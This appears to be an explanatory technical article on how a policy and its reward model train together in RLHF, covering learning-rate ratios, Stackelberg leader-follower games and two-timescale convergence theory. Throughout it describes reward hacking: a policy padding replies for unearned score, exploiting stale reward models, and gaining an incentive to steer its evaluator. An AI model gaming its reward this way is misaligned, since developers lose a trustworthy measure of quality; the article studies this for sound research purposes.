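# Which learner should move faster when a policy and its reward model train together

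## The policy, its reward model and the training loop between them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training AI systems toward goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a formula. It involves two learners, a policy and a reward model. The policy is the learner that acts, such as the language model that writes a chatbot's replies or the network that moves a robot's joints. The reward model is a learned function that scores the policy's output and stands in for what people want. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward comes with the task, like points in a video game, and the policy learns by trial and error to collect more of it. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), nobody can supply the true reward function in RLHF, so the system has to learn one from human feedback.

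Developers train the reward model on the policy's outputs, and they train the policy to increase the reward model's scores. They have to choose how quickly each model adapts by setting the learning rates, the number of training steps each gets, and how often people label new outputs. The speed ratio is the reward model's speed of adaptation divided by the policy's.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

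Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players without giving them the true score. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better one, and a neural network fitted to those picks supplied the reward. About an hour of these judgments was enough to teach new behaviours such as a backflip. While the policy acted and learned, people compared clips of its behaviour and the reward network was refitted to all the comparisons collected so far, so neither learner waited for the other to finish.

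Language models brought a more staged version. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI built InstructGPT in three phases:

1. Supervised fine-tuning. Labellers wrote model answers, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, on about 13,000 prompts.
2. Reward modelling. Labellers ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt, and a reward model with six billion parameters learned to predict the rankings, on 33,000 prompts.
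3. Reinforcement learning. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far the policy can move in one update, raised the policy's score under that reward model on 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels.

Phases 2 and 3 can repeat, with new comparisons of the latest policy's replies. In practice, most comparisons came from the supervised policies of phase 1, and the reward model was not updated during phase 3. The two founding examples therefore have very different speed ratios.

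Even on familiar outputs, a reward model predicts human preferences only roughly. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some groups of labellers and tested them on the group left out. The models predicted the preferred reply 69.6% of the time for the held-out group, compared with 72.4% for the labellers they had trained on.

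### The two objectives

Write $\theta$ for the adjustable parameters of the policy $\pi_\theta$ and $\phi$ for those of the reward model $r_\phi$. A prompt is $x$ and a reply is $y$. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, give the policy this objective, which training makes as large as possible:

$$J(\theta,\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

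The inner expectation is the average score of the policy's replies. The term after it is a penalty for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{KL}$ measures the drift, and $\beta$ weights the penalty. For a single reply, the penalty is $\beta$ times the natural logarithm of the reply's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. A reply that is ten times as likely under the policy therefore gets a penalty of about $2.3\beta$. Ouyang and colleagues added this penalty to limit overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

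The reward model has its own objective, an error that training makes as small as possible:

$$L(\theta,\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[\ell(x,y;\phi)\big]+\Omega(\phi)$$

Here $\ell$ is the error on one reply and $\Omega$ is a regularisation term that discourages extreme parameter values. In the simplest case $\ell$ is half the squared difference between the score $r_\phi(x,y)$ and the reply's true usefulness $U(x,y)$, a number that real labellers cannot provide.

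The policy and the reward model are coupled only because both parameters appear in both formulas. The policy's $\theta$ affects $L$ only by changing which replies are likely, and therefore which text the reward model has to score accurately. In $J$, changing the reward model's $\phi$ only changes the scores that replies receive. In game-theoretic formulations of this loop, Gauthier and colleagues make the policy the leader, while Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, give that role to the reward learner.

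### Learning a score from comparisons

People find it easier to say which of two replies is better than to put a number on either. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into scores. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(r_\phi(A)-r_\phi(B)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The loss for one comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made.

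Suppose the reward model scores reply A at 2 and reply B at 1. The gap is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will pick A 73% of the time. If the labeller picks A, the loss is $-\ln 0.73$, or 0.31. If the labeller picks B, the loss is $-\ln 0.27$, or 1.31, and the correction to the gap is nearly three times as strong. If many labellers compare the two replies and 73% choose A, the corrections cancel and the gap stays at 1. If 95% choose A, the gap grows to about 3. Christiano and colleagues liken the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the odds of a win.

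Scores of 102 and 101 would have produced the same losses, because only the gap enters the formula. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and developers have to set it themselves. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores until the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled theirs to a mean of zero and a constant spread. A bigger problem is that the loss constrains the model only on pairs that somebody compared, so the score for a reply unlike any of them is an extrapolation. In Gauthier and colleagues' version of $L$ for comparisons, one reply of each pair comes from the current policy and the other from a reference policy, so where the reward model gets its evidence still depends on $\theta$.

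### Four partners a policy can train with

Reward models are one of several kinds of network that train alongside a policy, and most of what researchers know about relative learning speeds comes from the other kinds.

A critic, or value function, predicts how much reward the policy will collect from its current state onward. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual loss as the squared difference between the critic's prediction for the current state and the reward just received plus the discounted prediction for the next state. The correct prediction changes as the policy improves and collects more reward, but any given policy has a correct prediction, and the reward is defined independently of the critic. A poor critic makes learning noisy or pushes individual updates in the wrong direction, but it does not change what counts as success.

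In language-model training, a critic is easy to mistake for a reward model. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that PPO adds a critic, another large language model, to the policy, the reward model and the frozen reference copy. He notes that a critic can have the same architecture as an outcome reward model, which predicts at every word or word fragment whether an answer will turn out correct. But the outcome reward model is trained on fixed labels, while the critic is trained on the current policy's own results. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues even started the critic from the reward model's parameters. The critic then kept learning alongside the policy while the reward model stayed frozen.

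A world model predicts what the environment will do next. In the notation of *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it approximates the transition function $P(s'\mid s,a)$, the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. This target is fixed, because gravity stays the same when a robot learns to walk. But the policy changes which states the model's data must cover. A robot that has started to run needs predictions about running, and the data so far may all be about standing. A policy can also exploit errors in the world model and do well in simulation, but the next trial on the real robot exposes those errors without a human judge.

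The discriminator comes from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces data such as images, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image came from a real collection rather than from the generator. The generator trains to raise that probability for its own images. Its immediate objective therefore depends on the discriminator and is meant to change during training. Once the generator produces realistic hands, for example, the discriminator has to detect other flaws, such as unrealistic teeth. The collection of real images is a fixed standard, available at every step. If the generator matched the collection perfectly, the best possible discriminator would output one half for every image.

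A reward model estimates human preference, which lies outside the training loop and may be fairly stable. But the policy has no other access to that preference, so between rounds of labelling the reward model defines what training pushes the policy toward. If the reward model errs in the policy's favour, the error appears as a high score, which is indistinguishable from success inside the loop. No real environment or stock of genuine examples automatically corrects such an error, so somebody has to collect fresh judgments or run some other independent check. Findings about how fast a critic should learn therefore do not automatically apply to a reward model, whose output is the policy's goal.

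### Kinds of language-model reward

Nearly all reward models for chatbots are built from language models, but what it takes to change them varies considerably with how they are built.

The simplest reward model is a prompted judge, an off-the-shelf model given grading instructions but no training for the task. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) prompted one to rate replies from 1 to 10. They averaged the ten possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge gave each, so an even split between 7 and 8 would give a score of 7.5. They then rescaled the scores to lie between −1 and 1.

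A trained scorer is the standard reward model, like InstructGPT's. Developers take a language model, add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of a reply into a single number, and train it on comparisons between replies with the Bradley–Terry loss. The comparisons can come from people or from another language model. Lee and colleagues compared a scorer trained on a language model's preferences with direct grading by a language model of the same size. Human evaluators preferred the summaries from the directly graded policy 60% of the time.

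A third possibility is a judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) uses reinforcement learning first to train such a judge and then to train the policy on the judge's rewards. Refitting this kind of reward model takes much more work than refitting a scorer's final layer, because it requires another round of reinforcement learning.

A language model can also write the reward as code or text. For a simulated robot, it may write a short program that adds points for forward speed and subtracts them for falling over. For open-ended writing, it may write a rubric, which is a list of criteria that a good reply should meet. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) trains the rubric writer itself, alternating with the policy. *EvoRS* (2026) points out that a rubric describes a good response but doesn't determine the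 number the policy receives, because something still has to apply the criteria and add up the results. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) counts prompts, verifier rules, thresholds and aggregation methods as parts of the reward function and recommends keeping versions of them all. In such a system $\phi$ includes text, and editing one sentence of a grading prompt can move the policy's target further than a thousand gradient steps on a scorer, so the learning rate alone is a poor measure of how fast the reward is changing.

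### Too slow or too fast

Suppose labellers compare replies of 50 to 200 words and mostly prefer the longer one. A reward model fitted to their choices gives points for length, and its data don't show where the preference ends. After some thousands of policy steps, the replies run to 800 words and the score is still rising, though no labeller ever judged replies that long. The reward model has gone stale because its training data are outputs that the policy no longer produces. Lee and colleagues use the same word for the problem, and *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) attributes unreliable reward signals to this widening mismatch, but adds that retraining the reward model at every iteration takes too much computation. Staleness can also be subtler. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) observes that as a policy improves, its replies to a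 given prompt become closer in quality, and an evaluator that could separate good from bad may be poor at separating good from slightly better.

If the developers refit the reward model every few steps, using only the latest replies, its scores can change direction during training. Once replies reach 250 words, the labellers start to favour the shorter one, the new scores reward brevity, and a policy still learning to write longer replies has to start shortening them. Its critic, trained to predict the old scores, is wrong as well. If the reward model also loses what it had learned about very short replies, the policy may make its replies too short and then have to lengthen them again. Christiano and colleagues had to plan for a reward that changes during training. They chose policy-gradient algorithms because these cope better with such changes, and for the robots they retuned the setting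 that keeps the policy exploring. A more worrying possibility, raised in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), is that an evaluator and a policy that adapt too closely to each other, without any outside check, can settle into shared shortcuts.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the trade-off for paid human labels in terms of the number of policy iterations between batches of new labels. Too few iterations waste much of the information in each batch, while too many let the policy move into regions where the reward model is unreliable. The second problem is hard to detect during training without labelled examples from the regions the policy is exploring.

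## Why the slower learner becomes the leader

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a choice before the other, the follower, chooses. The follower's best response is the option that gives it the best outcome given the leader's choice. A leader that can predict these responses commits to the choice that gives it the best outcome after the follower responds. That choice and the follower's best response to it form a Stackelberg equilibrium.

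*Oracles & Followers* (Gerstgrasser and Parkes, 2023) gives the example of two friends choosing between restaurants A and B. One friend gets 2 units of happiness from dinner together at A and 1 at B. The other gets 1 at A and 2 at B, and neither gets anything from eating alone. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. Without randomisation, there are two here, one where both go to A and one where both go to B, and the definition doesn't determine which one the friends reach. But if the first friend commits to A, the second gets 1 by going to A and 0 by going to B, so they meet at A. This works only if the commitment is firm.

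A second game is closer to the training loop. It is a one-feature version of a regression problem that Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, analyse. Suppose careful answers tend to run longer, so a reward model does well to give length some weight $w$, ideally 1. The policy can add an amount of padding $m$, between 0 and 2, which makes a reply longer but no better. The policy's unearned score and the reward model's error are

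$$\text{gain}=mw,\qquad \text{error}=\tfrac12(1-w)^2+\tfrac12(mw)^2$$

The first part of the error comes from undervaluing length, and the second from rewarding padding. The reward model's best response to padding $m$ is the weight $w=1/(1+m^2)$. If the weight is positive, the policy's best response is to pad as much as it can.

| | Padding | Weight on length | Policy's gain | Reward model's error |
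|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Reward model leads | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Policy leads | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A policy that leads pads half as much as it could, because the loss from a lower weight on length would outweigh the gain from more padding. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) restates the known result that the leader does at least as well as at any Nash equilibrium if the follower always has a single best response. The follower may do better or worse. Here the reward model benefits considerably from following but not from leading.

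### Slowness as commitment

The slower learner leads because a commitment only works if it stays in place while the other player responds. If the reward model makes 200 updates for each update of the policy, it has nearly settled on its best response before the policy changes again. The policy is therefore the leader, because whatever it does next will be scored by a reward model that has adapted to it.

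A gap in speed this wide is called timescale separation. When the reward model learns faster, developers refit it closely to the current policy between small policy steps, so the policy leads. When the policy learns faster, they train it close to its optimum against a reward model that changes slowly or not at all, so the reward model leads.

Zrnic and colleagues use spam to explain the reversal. If a filter stays in place for months, spammers do best by writing emails that get past it. If the provider retrains the filter every couple of hours and the spammers adapt once a week, the current filter hardly matters to them, because their emails have to get through after the next retraining. The same paper cites Möhlmann and Zalmanson's observation that ride-sharing drivers sometimes log off together, wait for the pricing algorithm to respond to the shortage, and come back when fares have surged.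 The drivers can lead the algorithm because it adapts much faster than they do.

### What "faster" can mean

The speed ratio has no single dial. Developers can speed up a reward model in at least four ways, with different effects.

- A larger learning rate makes each update bigger. Beyond some point the updates overshoot, and a reward model that bounces around its best response is no closer to it. Equal rates also don't guarantee equal speeds, since the same rate may change one network's output far more than another's.
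- More steps per round bring the reward model closer to the best fit for the data it has. If the batch is small, the extra steps mostly fit its accidents.
- More frequent updates shorten the time the policy spends training against old scores. Ten refits of 20 steps and one refit of 200 steps cost the same computation, but the single refit leaves the policy with an outdated reward model for ten times as long. Frequent refits need a steady supply of fresh labels, however.
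- A shorter data window changes the target of the fit. With ten equal batches in the pool, the newest counts for a tenth, and even unlimited training takes the reward model to a best response to a mixture of past policies. Dropping the old batches fixes this, at the risk of forgetting what they taught.

In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward network on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new labels still had enough influence as more were collected.

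### Two timescales, step by step

The mathematics behind timescale separation is two-timescale stochastic approximation, which *Convergence Rate in Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation with State (Time)-Dependence* (2025) traces to Ermoliev in 1983 and Borkar in 1997. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) motivates it with a program that calls a long iterative subroutine at every step. The traditional method runs the subroutine almost to completion each time, while the two-timescale method runs both loops at once and takes smaller steps in the outer one.

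Let the policy be the slow learner and the reward model the fast one. After $n$ updates their parameters are $\theta_n$ and $\phi_n$, and they change by

$$\theta_{n+1}=\theta_n+a(n)\big[g(\theta_n,\phi_n)+\text{noise}\big],\qquad \phi_{n+1}=\phi_n+b(n)\big[h(\theta_n,\phi_n)+\text{noise}\big]$$

Here $g$ and $h$ are the directions in which the policy and the reward model would move without noise. The step sizes $a(n)$ and $b(n)$ must each sum to infinity, so that neither learner stalls before converging, and their squares must have finite sums, so that the noise averages out. The timescales separate if $a(n)=o(b(n))$, which means that $a(n)/b(n)$ shrinks to zero. For example, $a(n)=1/n$ and $b(n)=1/n^{0.6}$ satisfy all three conditions. The reward model's step size is then about 16 times the policy's at the thousandth update and 100 times at the hundred-thousandth.

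Borkar (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales*, sets out the standard argument, which goes as follows in this notation:

1. Hold the policy still. While the reward model covers a noticeable distance, the policy barely moves, so the reward model behaves as if $\theta$ were a constant. Borkar's word for the policy here is "quasi-static". Konda and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Convergence rate of linear two-time-scale stochastic approximation*, compare the effect to fixing the slow variable and running the fast iteration forever.
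2. Let the reward model settle. Suppose that for each fixed $\theta$ it has a single stable resting point $\phi^*(\theta)$, which changes smoothly with $\theta$. The distance between $\phi_n$ and $\phi^*(\theta_n)$ then shrinks to zero.
3. Substitute. On the policy's timescale the reward model has always just settled, so the policy's direction of movement is $g(\theta,\phi^*(\theta))$, which depends on $\theta$ alone.
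4. Follow the policy to rest. If this simpler process has a single stable resting point $\theta^*$, the pair converges to $(\theta^*,\phi^*(\theta^*))$ with probability one.

The argument also assumes that the parameters stay bounded, which usually takes a separate proof. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives one for data in which each sample depends on the previous one.

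Step 2 is the weak point when the reward model is the fast learner. A large network can fit the current comparisons equally well with many parameter settings that disagree about replies nobody has compared. Regularisation may single out one of these settings, but the network may still have many local optima. Borkar shows that when the fast learner has several resting points, the theory only confines the slow learner to a set of possible directions at each moment, and the slow learner may never come to rest. In theory, the policy is better suited to the fast role. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the fact that a penalty for drifting from a reference model gives the follower exactly one best response, with an explicit formula. This holds for the policy as a probability distribution, but a network trained by gradient steps may not find that response.

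Step sizes in real training rarely shrink as the theory requires, and the two learners' step sizes often differ only modestly. In a game between two language models in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), the follower's learning rate is only 2.5 times the leader's. *The Bias of Nonlinear Two-Time-scale Stochastic Approximation under Constant Step-Sizes* (2026) shows that with constant step sizes, some error remains however long training runs, and that the follower's lag adds error to the leader's updates.

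Suppose each update closes a tenth of the gap between the reward model and its best response, while the policy's movement shifts that best response by one unit per update. The gap settles at 9 units, since the policy widens it to 10 and the reward model's update brings it back to 9. If the policy moves a tenth as fast, the gap settles at 0.9. Cutting both learning rates by a factor of ten would instead leave the gap at 9.9, slightly above the original 9. *Stationary Bias and Extrapolation in Nonlinear Two-Timescale Stochastic Approximation* (2026) makes the general distinction that smaller steps for both learners reduce the random fluctuations, but only changing the ratio of their step sizes separates their timescales. A fixed ratio can still be enough for convergence under stricter conditions on the two update rules.

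### Choosing the order of play

Zrnic and colleagues study strategic classification, in which people adapt to a model that makes decisions about them. For example, loan applicants who learn how credit scores work may open extra credit cards to raise their scores. Earlier work assumed that people respond instantly, so the decision-maker always led. Zrnic and colleagues let both sides learn and let the decision-maker choose its speed. A proactive decision-maker updates less often than the people do, and a reactive one updates more often. Each epoch has one update of the slower side followed by $\tau$ updates of the faster side.

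A proactive decision-maker has to find the best model to commit to without knowing what the agents want. Its algorithm shifts the model slightly in a random direction, waits for the agents to adapt, records the loss and uses it to choose the next step. If the loss after adaptation is a convex function of the model, and the agents come close to their best responses within each epoch, the average loss approaches that of the equilibrium in which the decision-maker leads. The bound on the average excess loss shrinks slowly, with the fourth root of the number of epochs, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many epochs.

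Epochs of a fixed length $\tau$ above some threshold can give the same rate as lengthening ones. This holds for agents that follow their gradients on a sufficiently curved objective and start each epoch where they finished the last. If they started afresh each time, the extra loss would keep accumulating. The proof concerns agents, but it suggests a reason to keep training a fast reward model from its latest parameters when each round is short.

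A reactive decision-maker needs only ordinary gradient descent, since it is fitting its model to the agents' current behaviour. As $\tau$ and then the number of epochs grow, both sides' average losses approach those of the equilibrium in which the agents lead. But this half of the theorem assumes that the agents, besides being slow, judge each action by how it turns out after the decision-maker has reacted, and learn to do well by that measure.

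In a zero-sum game, where one side's loss is the other's gain, following is never worse than leading. Strategic classification is usually not zero-sum, and the paper's other main result is that both sides can prefer the agents to lead. Zrnic and colleagues show this in two common models. In the linear regression model, agents can shift their features by a distance of up to $B$ to raise their predicted outcome. The order makes no difference when $B$ is at most 1, but both sides strictly prefer the agents to lead when $B$ is larger. In the logistic regression model, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no label, only agents whose true label is negative shift their features. Neither side does worse when the agents lead, and in some cases both do better.

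The simulations behind this second result used 100 data points and ran for 50,000 epochs of 200 fast updates each. With $B=2$, both sides did better when the agents led if 10% or 50% of the labels were positive. At 90%, where few agents have reason to manipulate, the two equilibria coincided, as they did for every share of positive labels when $B=1$. A similar pattern appeared in simulations that replaced the limit on movement with a penalty proportional to the square of the distance moved.

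Zrnic and colleagues say no one has yet found general conditions under which an agent should prefer to lead or to follow. They also assume the agents cannot choose their own speed. If both could choose and both wanted to lead, each might slow down to outwait the other, possibly until they stopped interacting.

### Does the result carry over to reward models?

In RLHF, the policy takes the place of the agents and the reward model takes the place of the decision-maker. A reactive decision-maker corresponds to a reward model that learns faster than the policy, and a proactive one to a reward model that learns more slowly. The same developers set both speeds, so neither learner has to outwait the other. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes RLHF in the proactive form, with the designer of the reward model as leader and the policy as follower. On that view, reward hacking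 is a follower's correct response to a badly specified commitment, much like a contractor fulfilling a badly written contract.

The proof that following is preferable in logistic regression depends on more than the shape of the loss, so the preference may not carry over to reward models. The loss itself does match when a reward model's scores are a weighted sum of features, because fitting the model with the Bradley–Terry loss is then logistic regression on the differences between the features of two replies.

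The decision-maker's half of the proof relies on the agents' best response also being the one that most harms the decision-maker's accuracy. This is true when labels are fixed and only negative cases move, because every gain for an agent then pushes a prediction further from the truth. When a reward model compares two replies, however, labellers may prefer the policy's reply, so raising its score can make the prediction more accurate. Suppose two replies have equal scores, which gives a loss of 0.69, and padding raises the score of the policy's reply by 1 without affecting the labellers. The average loss rises to 1.01 if they prefer that reply 30% of the time, but falls to 0.61 if they prefer it 70% of the time, because the new score matches their preferences better. In the second case the policy's gain is not the reward model's worst case, so the proof fails, though its conclusion may still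 hold.

The source of the second reply also matters. When both replies in a pair come from the current policy and carry the same padding, the padding cancels out of the difference, and the reward model gets no evidence for discounting it. The linear result has a related weakness because its regression has no constant term. With one, the decision-maker could subtract a shift that all the agents made.

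The assumption that labels stay fixed is also doubtful. Opening three new credit cards does not change how likely a loan applicant is to repay, but labellers judge the whole reply, including any padding, and may come to prefer a shorter one. A policy can also improve its replies, as it is trained to do. New labels then record the improvement, and it would be a mistake to treat the policy's movement as manipulation.

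Linear utilities may matter less. When scores follow a normal distribution with fixed variance, the KL penalty for shifting the mean is proportional to the square of the shift, as is the penalty in the second set of simulations. But a reward model built from a language model is far from linear in its parameters, and none of the paper's theorems cover that case.

In the padding game, the policy gains more when it leads (0.5 against 0.4), but unlike an applicant's gain, the increase is only unearned score and doesn't benefit a person. The developers would welcome the fall in padding and in prediction error, both of which depend on the policy anticipating the reward model's response.

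### The leader's place and the leader's foresight

A leader in the full sense takes into account how its move will change the follower. Let $\phi^*(\theta)$ be the reward model's best response to the policy. The leading policy wants to maximise $J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta))$, in which $\theta$ appears twice, so the chain rule gives two terms:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}+\left(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi}$$

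This is the total derivative. Its first term is the usual policy gradient, which improves the replies under the current scores. The second term captures how changing the policy changes the scores.

To find $d\phi^*/d\theta$, start from the fact that the reward model's error $L$ is flat at its minimum, so $\partial L/\partial\phi=0$ at $\phi^*(\theta)$. This stays true as $\theta$ changes, so the derivative of the whole condition with respect to $\theta$ must also be zero:

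$$\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial\phi\,\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial\phi^2}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}=-\left(\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial\phi^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial\phi\,\partial\theta}$$

Fiez and colleagues base their leader's update on this formula, which requires the matrix of second derivatives to be invertible. For a reward model with six billion parameters, like InstructGPT's, the matrix has $3.6\times10^{19}$ entries, so exact calculation is infeasible.

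Most practical methods leave out the second term. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar, 2020) does so explicitly in its algorithms, including one in which the policy leads a world model. These algorithms train the follower for many steps, move the leader slowly, and use only the first-order approximation $\partial J/\partial\theta$ for the leader's gradient.

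In the padding game, the two terms are

$$\frac{d(\text{gain})}{dm}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{1+m^2}}_{\text{direct}}\;\underbrace{-\,\frac{2m^2}{(1+m^2)^2}}_{\text{through the reward model}}$$

The two terms cancel at $m=1$, where a policy that accounts for the reward model's response stops. The direct term alone is always positive, so a policy that uses only this term keeps adding padding while the reward model keeps lowering the weight on length. They end at the Nash equilibrium, $m=2$ and $w=0.2$, which is also where they would have ended with the reward model leading. However slow this policy is, it leads without accounting for how the reward model will respond.

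The same problem appears outside this example. Without the second term, and with no active constraints on the parameters, training can only settle where $\partial J/\partial\theta$ and $\partial L/\partial\phi$ are both zero. Neither condition contains a learning rate, so changing the speed ratio cannot create a new resting point. It can still determine which resting points are stable, which one training reaches, and how badly the scores mislead the policy along the way. For language models, the path training takes may matter more than where it would settle, since developers usually stop long before it settles.

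Zero-sum games, where $J=-L$, are an exception. In these games $\partial J/\partial\phi$ is zero wherever the follower has settled, so the second term vanishes and the first-order approximation is exact. Training a policy with its reward model isn't a zero-sum game, because a reward model can be accurate and give high scores at the same time.

A slow learner can account for the other side's reaction without calculating the missing term. In Zrnic and colleagues' simulations, the slower side tries an action, lets the other side adapt, and then looks at the result, which already includes the reaction. A policy could do the same only if developers refitted the reward model before scoring each trial change, which would take an enormous amount of compute. Policy-gradient training instead scores each reply with the current reward model.

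Gerstgrasser and Parkes prove that two standard reinforcement learning methods can fail to find the leader's best policy even when the follower responds at once. Their example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a leader can secure cooperation by threatening to punish defection. A follower that has already adapted to the threat never defects, so the leader gets no training on what to do after a defection and can unlearn the punishment. Their remedy is to include the follower's adaptation in the leader's training episodes.

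A learner can also anticipate the other without being slower. LOLA, a method for training interacting agents, adds a term for how one agent's move affects the other's next small learning step. Fiez and colleagues point out that LOLA uses the opponent's learning rate in place of the inverse matrix, and that training may then settle at points that are neither Nash nor Stackelberg equilibria.

Foresight gives a policy an incentive to steer the reward model, which does not necessarily benefit the people the policy serves. In the padding game, this steering happens to reduce padding. Gauthier and colleagues have tested how restoring the missing term affects a language model, and their experiment is covered later with the retrained reward models.

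A reward model can also be the leader without being chosen for how the policy will respond to it. InstructGPT's reward model was the leader because it stayed fixed while the policy trained, but most of its training comparisons came from supervised policies. To account for the policy's response, the developers would have had to choose the reward model that was most accurate on the replies of a policy trained against that same model.

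## Actor-critic learning with a fast critic or a fast actor

Actor-critic learning trains a policy (the actor) alongside a critic. Researchers have analysed it as a two-timescale process since the late 1990s.

After each action, both learners respond to the same number, the temporal-difference error $\delta$:

$$\delta=r+\gamma V(s')-V(s),\qquad V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+b\,\delta,\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+a\,\delta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(u\mid s)$$

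Here $u$ is the action, $r$ is its reward, and $V(s)$ and $V(s')$ are the critic's predictions for the states before and after the action. The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A positive $\delta$ means the action turned out better than the critic predicted, so the critic raises its prediction and the actor makes the action more likely. The step size $a$ sets the actor's speed, and $b$ sets the critic's.

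An error in the critic's estimate $V(s)$ shifts $\delta$ equally for every action the policy might have taken, so it adds noise but cancels on average. An error in $V(s')$ biases the policy update, because different actions lead to different states and any action that leads to an overrated state looks better than it is.

### Why critics are usually fast

Most actor-critic methods make $b$ much larger than $a$, so the critic has nearly learned the current policy's value before the policy changes. This imitates policy iteration, a planning method that alternates between fully computing a policy's value and switching to better actions. Suppose a robot can either press a button for a reward of 1 at each step or do nothing, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If policy iteration starts with a policy of doing nothing, that policy's value is 0. Pressing the button once would earn 1, which is better, so the policy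 switches to pressing it at every step. The new policy's value is $1/(1-0.9)=10$, and the method stops because no other action improves on it.

Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin (2022), in *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?*, describe this arrangement as a Stackelberg game in which the actor leads and the critic follows. They also point out that a nearly constant policy makes the critic's update essentially linear. Simple critics, which predict value as a weighted sum of features, are then safe to use.

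*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that convergence requires the critic to learn faster than the actor. The proof it cites, by Konda and Tsitsiklis, does require this, but other proofs don't. The survey also says that the critic's features must span the gradients $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, the directions in which training can change the policy's choices. The critic's remaining error then doesn't bias the policy's gradient, however large that error is.

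### How much faster the critic should be

The early proofs let the ratio of the two step sizes grow to infinity and didn't give a convergence rate. *A Finite-Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor-Critic Methods* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gave the first one for the standard algorithm, in which both learners take one step per action. The critic uses linear features, and the goal is to maximize average reward per step, so $\delta$ subtracts a running average of the reward and has no discount.

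Suppose the actor's steps shrink as $t^{-\sigma}$ and the critic's as $t^{-\nu}$, with $\nu<\sigma$. The bound on the squared gradient of the policy's performance, which is zero when no small change to the policy helps, is then proportional to

$$\frac{1}{t^{1-\sigma}}+\frac{\log t}{t^{\nu}}+\frac{1}{t^{2(\sigma-\nu)}}$$

plus a constant for what the critic's features cannot express. A slower actor makes the first term worse, since the policy takes longer to improve. The second term reflects noise in the updates. The third comes from the policy's drift, which keeps moving the critic's target, and it shrinks faster when the speeds are further apart.

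Wu and colleagues choose $\sigma=3/5$ and $\nu=2/5$. Ignoring the logarithm, all three terms then shrink as $t^{-2/5}$, and any other choice would slow at least one of them. If the two step sizes start equal, the critic's step size is about 4 times the actor's after a thousand steps and 10 times after a hundred thousand. A moderate, slowly growing gap therefore gives the best bound. Bringing the squared gradient below $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $\epsilon^{-2.5}$ samples, so halving $\epsilon$ takes about 5.7 times as much data.

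Widening the gap between the learners' speeds can waste data. Earlier analyses studied algorithms that retrain the critic from scratch before every policy step. These algorithms needed about $\epsilon^{-4}$ samples, so halving the error took 16 times as much data. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the information lost when the critic starts over, even when the policy has barely changed.

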